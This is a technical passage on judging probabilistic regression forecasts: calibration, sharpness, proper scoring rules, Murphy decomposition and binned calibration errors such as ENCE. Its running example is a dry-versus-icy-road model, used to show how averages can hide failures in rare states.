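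Gneiting and colleagues simulated such a forecaster. In each of 10,000 cases they drew μ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an outcome from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and predicted the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster always predicted the overall distribution of outcomes, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Both PIT histograms were flat, and the 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. The ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

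Training objectives can also fail to penalise a network that ignores its inputs. *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Cui, Hu and Zhu, 2020) trains a network in two stages. The first minimises the negative log-likelihood. The second draws random samples from the network's predictive distributions and reduces the distance between the pool of samples and the pool of observed outcomes. A network that ignored its inputs could make the two pools match, so the network has to learn how outcomes depend on the inputs in the first stage. It apparently did so in the paper's tests. On data from a bike-sharing scheme, the average gap between stated and observed coverage fell from 0.054 to 0.006, and the error of the mean prediction also fell slightly.

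### Sharpness

Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, whatever the outcomes. Two common measures, for N predictions with intervals from lᵢ to hᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, are

mean width = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − lᵢ)

root mean predicted variance = √((1/N) Σ σᵢ²)

Smaller values mean sharper predictions. Neither formula includes the outcome, so sharpness alone doesn't make a prediction good. A model that predicts a single point with certainty is as sharp as possible but almost always wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They applied it to 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States. A method that used readings from nearby weather towers and distinguished between wind regimes produced 90% intervals with an average width of 5.3 metres per second and coverage of 88.4%. The intervals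 from a standard time-series method had an average width of 6.6 metres per second and coverage of 90.4%.

In the running example the principle gives the wrong answer. The constant-width model has a width of 2 × 1.70 = 3.40 everywhere. The state-dependent model has a width of 3.29 on dry road and 10.53 on ice, which gives a mean of

0.98 × 3.29 + 0.02 × 10.53 = 3.43

Both models' intervals cover about 90% of all transitions, so anyone who checks only overall coverage and mean width will choose the constant-width model, even though it fails on ice.

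The margin is small and depends on the level of the interval. If the constant-width model uses the overall distribution of errors around every mean prediction, as it does after recalibration at all levels, its 99% intervals are 5.94 wide. The state-dependent model's 99% intervals have a mean width of 5.38, so the order reverses. The root mean predicted variance is 1.09 for both models. Gneiting and colleagues warn that the mean width is not enough when widths vary, and recommend box plots of the widths from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Those plots would not show the problem here, because the icy 2% of intervals lie beyond the 95th percentile.

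A marginally calibrated model can also be sharper than the true distribution. Gneiting and colleagues give a general recipe for such models, and one instance is easy to check. Suppose the outcomes are Gaussian with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half. In the noisy half, a forecaster states an equal mixture of two Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.2. In the quiet half, the forecaster states the same mixture with both standard deviations halved. The PIT values are exactly uniform over all cases. Yet the stated variances are 0.52 and 0.13 when the true ones are 1 and 0.01, so the average stated variance is about a third too low. The forecaster is overconfident in the noisy cases and underconfident in the quiet ones, and the two errors cancel when the PIT values are pooled.

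### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(F, y) to a predictive distribution F once the outcome y is known. It is proper if, whenever outcomes follow a distribution G, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than G itself:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution G, only the forecast G minimizes the expected score. A forecaster then gains nothing by reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest weather forecaster could not exploit. When two models are scored on the same test cases, the one with the lower average score is preferred.

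The logarithmic score is

S(F, y) = −log f(y)

where f is the density of F. It is the negative log-likelihood that the networks described earlier minimise in training. It punishes a forecast for giving low density to what happened, however close the bulk of the forecast was. For a Gaussian the penalty grows with the square of the error, so a few surprising outcomes can dominate the average.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predictive distribution function with a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

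CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first expectation punishes probability far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for honest spread. For a Gaussian with z = (y − μ)/σ, the score is

σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where φ is the standard normal density. The score has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single point. It needs no density and can be estimated from samples, which makes it convenient for episode costs that are often exactly zero and come from simulation. In the wind study, the regime-based method had a CRPS of 0.97 metres per second against 1.12 for the standard one, and it was ahead in each of seven months.

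The interval score evaluates only a central interval from l to h with stated coverage 1 − α:

(h − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l

(h − l) if l ≤ y ≤ h

(h − l) + (2/α)(y − h) if y > h

The interval score is the interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, 2/α times the distance of the miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20. With the factor 2/α, forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles they actually believe. Raising the upper end by a small amount ε adds ε to the width and reduces the penalty by (2/α)ε whenever the outcome lies above, so the two effects balance on average when the chance of exceeding the upper end is α/2.

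For a one-sided bound on cost, the corresponding penalty is the quantile score. If q is the stated 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95(y − q) for a cost y above it and 0.05(q − y) for a cost below it. The penalty for an underestimate is 19 times that for an overestimate of the same size. The 90% interval score is 20 times the sum of the quantile scores of its two endpoints.

A single bad step on ice shows how differently the rules react. Suppose the position error is 6.4, or two true standard deviations. We can compare a Gaussian forecast that has the correct standard deviation of 3.2 with one that has the dry-road value of 1:

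| Score | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 21.4 | 4.1 |
| CRPS | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 90% interval score | 98.4 | 33.3 |

### Scoring the two example models

The expected interval score of each model takes two steps. The first is the mean distance by which a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ overshoots an interval of ± c, counting an error inside the interval as zero:

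2σ [ φ(c/σ) − (c/σ)(1 − Φ(c/σ)) ]

The second is to multiply this distance by 20 and add the width.

| Model | Road | Width | Mean overshoot | Overshoot × 20 | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width | Dry | 3.40 | 0.0366 | 0.73 | 4.13 |
| Constant-width | Icy | 3.40 | 1.2053 | 24.11 | 27.51 |
| State-dependent | Dry | 3.29 | 0.0418 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| State-dependent | Icy | 10.53 | 0.1337 | 2.67 | 13.20 |

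Weighting the roads by their shares gives

constant-width: 0.98 × 4.13 + 0.02 × 27.51 = 4.60

state-dependent: 0.98 × 4.13 + 0.02 × 13.20 = 4.31

The score ranks the models correctly, which mean width did not. But the average scores differ by only 7%, while on ice the constant-width model's score is more than twice as high as the other model's. About 98% of the gap in the averages comes from the 2% of transitions on ice. If ice made up 0.2% of transitions, the gap would shrink to less than 1%, although a driver who met ice would be in just as much danger. Someone who sees only the averages could reasonably decide the simpler model is good enough.

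The ranking is also less certain than it looks. With 1,000 independent transitions, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.13, since it rests on about 20 icy steps. The other two scores lead to the same order, with even smaller gaps on average. Here the constant-width model again states the overall distribution of errors around every mean prediction:

| Score | Constant-width, all roads | State-dependent, all roads | Constant-width, ice | State-dependent, ice |
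|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval score | 4.60 | 4.31 | 27.5 | 13.2 |
| CRPS | 0.595 | 0.589 | 2.10 | 1.81 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.473 | 1.442 | 3.87 | 2.58 |

### What a score is made of

An average score mixes several qualities of a forecast, which can be separated exactly. Let the entropy e(π) be the expected penalty for stating a distribution π when outcomes follow π, and let d(F, π) be the extra expected penalty for stating F instead. For a proper score, d is never negative.

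Now group the cases by forecast. Let π_F be the distribution of outcomes among all cases that received the forecast F, and let π̄ be the overall distribution of outcomes. The average score within a group is e(π_F) + d(F, π_F). Averaging over the groups and splitting the first term gives

E[S(F, Y)] = e(π̄) − E[d(π̄, π_F)] + E[d(F, π_F)]

or uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is the score of the input-blind forecaster and depends only on the outcomes. Resolution measures how much the outcomes differ between groups with different forecasts, and so how much information the forecasts carry. Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, and is zero when the forecasts are auto-calibrated. Bröcker proved the formula for outcomes with finitely many values, and Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extended it to all kinds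 of forecast.

Pohle illustrates it with forecasters for the simulation described above, in which the outcome has mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster observes μ only with added noise, which here has variance 0.5. The values are for the logarithmic score, and the uncertainty is 1.766 for every forecaster.

| Forecaster | Stated mean | Stated variance | Resolution | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
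| Input-blind | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |
| Informed | μ | 1 | 0.347 | 0 | 1.419 |
| Sign-reversed | −μ | 1 | 0.347 | 2 | 3.419 |
| Noisy | μ + noise | 1 | 0.203 | 0.106 | 1.669 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | ⅔(μ + noise) | 1.33 | 0.203 | 0 | 1.563 |

The sign-reversed forecaster has as much information as the informed one but uses it backwards. Recalibration improves the noisy forecaster's score but leaves its resolution unchanged.

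Proper scores measure calibration and resolution together, though they are often loosely said to measure calibration and sharpness. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, describes a scoring rule as unifying calibration and sharpness "in a single criterion". In the table, three forecasters state a variance of 1 and are equally sharp, but their resolutions differ and their scores range from 1.419 to 3.419. Pohle shows that maximising sharpness is equivalent to maximising resolution when the forecasts are auto-calibrated, provided that one measures sharpness by the entropy that belongs to the score. The principle of Gneiting and colleagues holds under the same condition, as Alexander Tsyplakov proved in 2011.

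Papers also define "sharpness" differently. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) uses it as another name for resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) follows an older usage from meteorology, in which sharpness is uncertainty minus resolution.

The proviso about entropy matters in the running example because the constant-width model is auto-calibrated if the predicted position carries no information about the road surface. A stricter calibration test on the forecasts alone would then not have detected its fault. Comparing interval widths favoured the wrong model because interval width is not the entropy of any of these scores. The mean entropy for the logarithmic score favours the state-dependent model, at 1.442 against 1.473 for the constant-width model.

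*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the missing information explicit by adding a term for what the forecaster could have known but did not use. Take the model that states a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, before recalibration turns it into the constant-width model. Its logarithmic score is

1.511 = 0.038 + 0.031 + 1.442

The first part, 0.038, is miscalibration, which recalibration by a single map removes. The second, 0.031, is the loss from ignoring the road surface, and only a model that responds to ice can remove it. The third is the noise that remains when the surface is known.

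These terms are harder to estimate than to define. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that, even for yes-or-no events, researchers still disagree about the exact form of the terms after half a century. For full distributions, Pohle considers estimation problematic in general because few cases share the same forecast, and concludes that sharpness remains useful in practice because it is easy to measure.

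A lower score also does not imply better calibration, since higher resolution can outweigh worse reliability. Proper scores can disagree on which of two imperfect models is better, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. For example, the noisy forecaster with a noise variance of 0.8 has a logarithmic score of 1.82, worse than the input-blind forecaster's 1.77. But the mean squared error of its predictions is 1.8, better than the input-blind forecaster's 2.

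### How far the common measures agree

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Wibbeke and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, ranked the datasets by each measure, and correlated the rankings. On the real data, the measures formed two groups. One contained the logarithmic score, the CRPS, the interval score and the quantile score, along with sharpness and the root mean squared error. The other contained measures that compare stated and observed frequencies or error sizes, including the calibration score of Kuleshov and colleagues. Measures within a group largely agreed, but the two groups ranked the datasets partly in reverse order. On the synthetic data, most of the negative correlations disappeared.

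This test ranks datasets rather than rival models for the same data, which probably explains part of the conflict. When a dataset's outcomes are unpredictable, even a perfect model has large errors, wide intervals and high scores because the uncertainty term is high, but its calibration curve is unaffected.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model before and after recalibration, using four methods and ignoring changes of less than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse. The proper scores often hardly changed. Similarly, in the running example, recalibrating the model with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere lowers its logarithmic score by 2.5%, which would count as no change.

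In a third experiment, Wibbeke and colleagues took predictions designed to be perfectly calibrated and multiplied all the predicted means by 0.9 to make them worse. The logarithmic score reliably got worse, but the other proper scores often improved. The way the predictions were constructed may explain this, rather than a serious failure of those scores. The predicted means were random draws around the true outcomes, so the predictions resemble those of the noisy forecaster in the table above. Such predictions have uniform PIT values but are not auto-calibrated, and pulling them towards the overall mean can improve them.

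In the experiments, results became consistent at about 500 to 1,000 test cases. The smallest datasets, with about 200 cases or fewer, had the lowest detection rates over 100 repetitions.

The most stable measure in these tests was the coverage width-based criterion. It is the mean interval width divided by the range of the outcomes, multiplied by 1 + exp(50 × shortfall) if coverage falls short of the stated level. It directly implements "sharpness subject to calibration" and has the same weakness. Neither example model is penalized, since their exact coverages are 90.1% and 90%, and the constant-width model scores better. Wibbeke and colleagues warn that the criterion can miss local faults when well-calibrated regions balance badly calibrated ones. Overall, they recommend the expected normalized calibration error, which compares stated and observed error sizes within each group of predictions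 with similar stated uncertainty.

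## Calibration error in bins, and how binning distorts it

In regression, "expected calibration error" (ECE) refers to two different measures. The first averages the gap over the probability levels of the calibration curve, using every test case at each level. The second sorts the cases into bins by stated uncertainty and averages the gap between stated and observed error over the bins.

Recent papers use the name in both senses. *Cross linguistic cognitive load estimation via hierarchical attention in English translation education* measures the coverage of central intervals at six levels from 50% to 95% and averages how far the coverage is from the stated level. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Collaborative Filtering via Heteroscedastic Bayesian Neural Networks*, on recommender systems, groups cases by predicted standard deviation and compares each group's root mean squared error with its mean predicted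 standard deviation.

The two measures can give completely different results for the same model. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, give an example with outcomes from a standard Gaussian. For each case, the forecaster draws z independently from another standard Gaussian and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with scale |z|. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, so the PIT values are exactly uniform and the level-based error is zero, even though the predicted scale is random and unrelated to the outcome.

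Levi and colleagues found the same with a trained network after replacing its standard deviations with random numbers between 1 and 10. They recalibrated the network with Kuleshov and colleagues' method, which applies a single map to every prediction, and the calibration curve lay almost on the diagonal. But when they sorted the cases by stated uncertainty, the errors were no larger where the stated uncertainty was larger.

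### From classification to the ENCE

The binned measure comes from classification, where a model states the probability of a yes-or-no event. Cost limits produce such events, for example whether an episode will exceed its budget. Divide the n forecasts into bins of similar probability. If bin j holds nⱼ forecasts with mean f̄ⱼ, and the event occurs in a share ȳⱼ of them, then

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) |f̄ⱼ − ȳⱼ|

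Suppose a critic gives 800 episodes an average 2% chance of exceeding the budget and another 200 an average 20% chance. If 3% of the first group and 35% of the second exceed it, the expected calibration error (ECE), with each group as one bin, is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.038.

A continuous outcome such as position offers no event to count. Levi and colleagues therefore replaced the frequency of the event with the squared error. In their definition a model with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) is calibrated if

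E[(y − μ(x))² | σ(x) = σ] = σ² for every σ

In words, among all cases with the same stated standard deviation, the mean squared error equals the stated variance. To measure this, they sort M test cases by stated standard deviation and cut the list into N bins of equal size. For each bin they calculate the root of the mean stated variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalized calibration error is the average relative gap:

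ENCE = (1/N) Σⱼ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ

Dividing by RMVⱼ keeps the bins with the largest errors from dominating the average. Here is an example with 1,000 transitions in four bins:

| Bin | RMV | RMSE | Relative gap | Variance of standardized errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 30% | 1.69 |

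The ENCE is (10 + 0 + 10 + 30)/4 = 12.5%. This average does not show the direction of the gaps. The model is overconfident in bins 1 and 4 and underconfident in bin 3. The largest gap is in bin 4, where the predicted uncertainty is highest.

Levi and colleagues measured the ENCE of a network that locates objects in images of road scenes. The network was overconfident, with an ENCE between 13% and 25% for the four numbers that describe an object's position and size. Multiplying every standard deviation by a single factor, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced the ENCE to between 5% and 8%. Recalibrating by probability levels, using the map of Kuleshov and colleagues, also helped considerably, reducing it to between 4% and 13%.

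Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, proposes a variant that uses standardized errors, z = (y − μ)/σ. If the model is calibrated and its errors average zero, their variance vⱼ should be 1 in every bin. The z-variance error is

ZVE = exp( (1/N) Σⱼ |ln vⱼ| )

A perfect ZVE is 1. Because of the logarithm, a variance twice the right size scores as badly as one half the right size. In the example, the ZVE is 1.26, so the variances are wrong by a factor of about 1.26 on average. The ZVE also detects some mismatches that the ENCE misses, because it divides each error by its own stated uncertainty.

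Neither measure checks the shape of the distribution. Suppose that an episode costs 20 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 6. A Gaussian prediction with these values has the right variance, so its ENCE is zero with unlimited data. But its 95% quantile is 11.9, and costs exceed that 10% of the time. The quantile calibration error, one of the measures compared by Wibbeke and colleagues, addresses this by measuring coverage at a chosen level within each bin of stated uncertainty. For a cost limit, coverage should be one-sided, for the reasons given earlier.

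### Why a perfect model scores above zero

On a finite test set, even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ENCE. The RMSE in each bin differs from its true value by chance, and ENCE takes absolute values, so these differences don't cancel across bins. The expected ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model is easy to derive for Gaussian errors.

Let each bin hold k = M/N independent cases whose true standard deviation is the stated σ. Then MSE/σ² is the average of k squared standard Gaussian variables, with mean 1 and variance 2/k. Taking the square root halves small relative deviations, so RMSE/σ has a standard deviation of about

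½ √(2/k) = 1/√(2k)

A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a mean absolute value of s√(2/π). The expected ENCE is therefore about

√(2/π) × 1/√(2k) = 1/√(πk) = √(N/(πM))

With 5,000 cases in 36 bins, the floor for a perfect model is 4.8%. It doubles with four times as many bins and halves with four times as much data. The relative fluctuations in the variance of standardized errors are twice as large, so the same model has a ZVE of about exp(2 × 0.048) = 1.10.

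Pernot found this growth with √N in simulations, also with 5,000 cases, and reports an ENCE of 5% for 36 bins. He then made the stated uncertainties 5% to 25% too large. With few bins, the ENCE stayed close to the correct relative error, but with more bins it began to rise with √N. This rise began at a higher number of bins when the error was larger. Small errors are hard to distinguish from none. By the calculation above, a model that states uncertainties 5% too large has an ENCE of about 6% with 36 bins, while a perfect model's ENCE averages 4.8% and varies by about 0.6 percentage points from one test set to another.

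The constant of proportionality depends on the shape of the error distribution. If κ is the kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the standardized errors, the floor is about √((κ − 1)/2) times its value for Gaussian errors, which have κ = 3. Heavier tails raise the floor, so no table of acceptable ENCE values can be universal.

Pernot's remedy is to calculate the ENCE for a range of bin numbers, fit a straight line against √N, and extend it to zero. If the 95% confidence interval for this intercept contains 0 (or 1 for the ZVE), the data are consistent with perfect calibration. He tried it on three sets of recalibrated predictions. One contains the energies of small organic molecules from the QM9 database, and the other two contain properties of materials. The table compares his fitted slopes with √(1/(πM)), the slope for Gaussian errors:

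| Dataset | Cases | Fitted ENCE slope | Gaussian slope | ENCE intercept | ZVE intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 13,885 | 0.0064 | 0.0048 | 0.019 | 1.027 |
| Diffusion | 2,040 | 0.013 | 0.0125 | 0.06 | 1.11 |
| Perovskite | 3,836 | 0.0149 | 0.0091 | 0.071 | 1.11 |

All three datasets show a small but statistically significant miscalibration. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021), the source of the QM9 predictions, reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. At the fitted slope, the floor accounts for about half of that. Before recalibration, the ENCE was about 30% for the diffusion data and probably about 25% for the perovskites, far above any plausible floor. The choice of bins matters far more for well-calibrated models than for models as poorly calibrated as these.

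The intercept works better as a test than as an estimate. For the model with uncertainties 5% too large, the true relative error is 4.8%, but a line fitted to the expected ENCE at 16, 36, 64 and 100 bins has an intercept of only about 2.8%, because the curve bends upwards. When a model predicts full distributions, one can also find the floor directly by repeatedly drawing artificial outcomes from its predictions and calculating the ENCE each time. One then checks whether the real ENCE lies above nearly all of the simulated values.

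The level-based error has a floor too, but a much lower one. At level p, the observed share of n independent cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying by √(2/π) and averaging over all levels gives

√(2/π) × (π/8) / √n ≈ 0.31/√n

For 5,000 cases this is 0.4 percentage points. It does not grow with the number of levels, since every level uses all n cases, whereas adding bins leaves fewer cases in each bin.

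### Errors that cancel inside a bin

The floor is a reason to use few, large bins, but large bins can understate the calibration error because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel. Suppose half of the cases in a bin have a stated standard deviation of 1.0 and a true one of 1.2, and the other half have a stated value of 1.2 and a true one of 1.0. The RMV and the RMSE are both 1.105, so the gap is zero. With a separate bin for each half, the gaps are 20% and 17%. Cancellation also affects the ZVE, though less severely, and it is 1.07 with one bin and 1.44 with two.

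Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that for yes-or-no events the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error, apart from sampling noise. For any choice of bins, they constructed a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. The binned error is zero because the forecasts in each bin are too high half the time and too low the other half. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 ImageNet images. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

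The proof does not carry over to the ENCE, because the ENCE divides by the stated uncertainty in each bin and gives every bin the same weight. Finer bins can then lower the score of a faulty model. Take a model for the icy road that correctly states a standard deviation of 1 on dry road, and states 2 on ice, where the true value is 3.2. With equal-sized bins, all the icy transitions fall into the last one:

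| Number of bins | Gap in the last bin | ENCE with unlimited data | Floor for 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

With 50 bins, the last bin contains only ice and shows the full size of the fault. But the ENCE averages that bin with 49 good ones, which makes the fault too small to detect above the floor. For a safety check, the gap in the bin with the largest stated uncertainty is more informative than the ENCE.

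Bins of equal width would separate the icy transitions from the dry ones without needing 50 bins. If the range of stated standard deviations from 1 to 2 is cut into equal parts, the icy transitions all fall in the top bin and the dry ones in the bottom bin. The ENCE, calculated without the empty bins between them, is 30%. However, bins with few cases give noisy estimates. In a test of 5,000 transitions, the top bin would hold about 100, and chance alone would move its RMSE by about 7%. The uncertainty calibration error, another measure that Wibbeke and colleagues compared, uses bins of equal width but weights each by its number of cases, which again reduces the influence of the icy transitions.

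For classification, the evidence favours bins that hold equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generated artificial data from the curves, so the true calibration error was known. Bins with equal numbers of cases consistently gave less biased estimates. Many classifiers are nearly always very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases into the top bin and leave the others almost empty. They also found that the usual measure of calibration error can be too high or too low on a finite sample, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

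Wibbeke and colleagues used 10 bins in their comparison and saw no substantial change with 7 or 15. They suggest that about 100 cases per bin are enough, and call this an educated guess. By the formula above, a perfect Gaussian model still has an ENCE of 5.6% with bins of that size.

### Estimators with less bias

One correction subtracts the noise. For yes-or-no events, the squared gap in a bin of k cases is too large on average by the sampling variance of the observed share ȳ. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of this variance:

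(f̄ − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(k − 1)

The estimate of calibration error is an average over the bins, weighted by their size. Kumar and colleagues proved that, to reach a given relative accuracy with B bins, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of samples proportional to B, while the debiased one needs a number proportional to √B.

A similar correction is possible for stated variances. For each case let

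dᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²

which averages zero if the model is calibrated. In a bin of k independent cases, the squared average of the dᵢ exceeds the square of the true gap by their variance divided by k. Subtracting the sample variance divided by k therefore removes the bias exactly, although the result can be negative. The correction removes only noise, and faults that cancel within a bin remain hidden.

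Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method increases the number until one more bin would make the observed frequency fall from one bin to the next. They reason that a sensible classifier should be right more often when it is more confident, so a fall probably means that the bins have become too small. Choosing a recalibration method by this measure gave the same result as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard measure. The new measure was better than the debiased estimator for realistic, imperfectly calibrated models, but worse for perfectly calibrated ones.

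Their results also show that small calibration errors take a lot of data to detect. Even with the better measure, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected. A safety team may not have enough episodes to verify a stated 5% chance of exceeding the budget.

Kernel estimators avoid bins. For each forecast, they average the outcomes of all cases, giving more weight to those with similar forecasts. The bandwidth replaces the bin width and sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) notes that the results remain highly sensitive to the bandwidth. In the tests of Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty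 Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that binned and kernel estimators both fit the same underlying function, and therefore proposes choosing among these and other candidates by how well they predict on validation data.

Two methods from 2026 need neither bins nor a bandwidth. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by forecast and multiply the error of each by the error of its neighbour:

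(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁)

Here fᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent with mean zero, so the products average zero and there is no floor. If the forecasts in some range are too low by 0.1, both factors average 0.1 there and the product averages 0.01, the squared error. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap between true and stated probability across the range of forecasts. One could apply the same product to the dᵢ above, although the proofs cover only yes-or-no events.

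The reliability part of a proper score is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower the score. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates this amount by fitting a recalibration map on one part of the data and measuring the improvement on another. No fitted map can beat the best one on average, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true error in expectation. With scores that depend on the forecast, the method also covers the absolute gap in the ordinary ECE. On tasks built from real classifiers with known errors, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes-or-no events. It can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which is useful when only one of them is dangerous.

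All of these methods rely on the gap changing fairly smoothly with the forecast. With a continuous range of forecasts, no forecast occurs twice, so no finite dataset can distinguish a model whose 50% forecasts are all correct from one for which the true probability jumps between 0 and 100% from one forecast to the next. The squared calibration error is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them. Chatterjee and Barber give a general version of this result, which holds for every sample size.

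### What binning by stated uncertainty cannot detect

All of these measures fail on the constant-width model from the running example. After recalibration, the model predicts a standard deviation of 1.09 for every input, which equals its RMSE over all transitions. Because every case has the same stated uncertainty, there is effectively only one bin, and the gap in it is zero. Levi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the ENCE, and Busk and colleagues also note that such a model scores well even though its uncertainty estimates are of little use.

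Software will still cut the list into as many bins as the user requests, but the cuts are arbitrary because all the cases are tied. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, studied a milder form of the problem. Isotonic regression had left only 138 distinct uncertainties among the 13,885 QM9 predictions. With 50 bins, the ENCE was 0.063 in the original order and 0.33 when he sorted tied cases by error size. Random orders gave an average of 0.064, with a standard deviation of 0.004, but about 8% of them passed the intercept test for perfect calibration, which the original order had failed.

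If the file is in time order, the constant-width model's bins are stretches of driving, and a long icy stretch might show up by accident. Shuffling the transitions spreads the ice evenly over the bins. With 5,000 transitions and 36 bins, the model's expected ENCE is then between 7% and 8%, compared with 4.8% for the state-dependent model. It is higher because a mixture of dry and icy errors has heavy tails, which raise the ENCE floor. The difference between the models shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, so even this faint sign of the fault looks like sampling noise.

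Levi and colleagues suggest reporting the ENCE alongside the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the stated standard deviations divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 for the constant-width model and 0.30 for the state-dependent one. It is 0.47 for the random uncertainties between 1 and 10 in their own experiment, so a high value only shows that the uncertainty varies. Even a low ENCE and a high coefficient together don't rule out the fault. If ice is equally common at all speeds, a model whose intervals widen correctly with speed but ignore the road surface passes both checks, because every bin contains the same small share of icy transitions.

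Pernot distinguishes consistency, which is calibration given the stated uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration given the inputs (the conditional calibration defined earlier). The ENCE and the ZVE, with their usual bins, test only consistency. A consistent model is reliable to the extent that all cases with the same stated uncertainty are alike, so a driver on ice, whose case may differ from the others, needs adaptivity.

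Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, tested consistency and adaptivity in models that estimate blood pressure and detect irregular heartbeats from optical pulse sensors. They compared eight methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the best one depended on the measure and the scale at which they applied it. Checks of consistency and adaptivity gave useful practical information that measures over the whole test set did not provide.

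The same ENCE formula can test adaptivity if the bins are defined by the inputs, such as regions of the state space. With separate bins for dry road and ice, the constant-width model has a gap of 8% on dry road and 194% on ice.

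## Why a predictor can be right on average and wrong in rare states

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage in each group of states, weighted by each group's share of the transitions. The constant-width model covers 91.1% of transitions on dry road and only 40.5% on ice, but its overall coverage is still 90% because only 2% of transitions are on ice. Even if every icy transition fell outside its interval, overall coverage would drop only to 89.3%. That drop is smaller than the 1.9-point margin of error for a test of 1,000 independent transitions.

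### What average coverage guarantees for a group

Suppose that overall coverage is 1 − α and that a group makes up a share p of all transitions. The misses inside the group cannot outnumber the misses overall, so p times the group's miss rate is at most α. Therefore

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − α/p

| Group's share of transitions | Guaranteed coverage if 90% overall | If 99% overall | If 99.8% overall |
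|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 98% | 99.6% |
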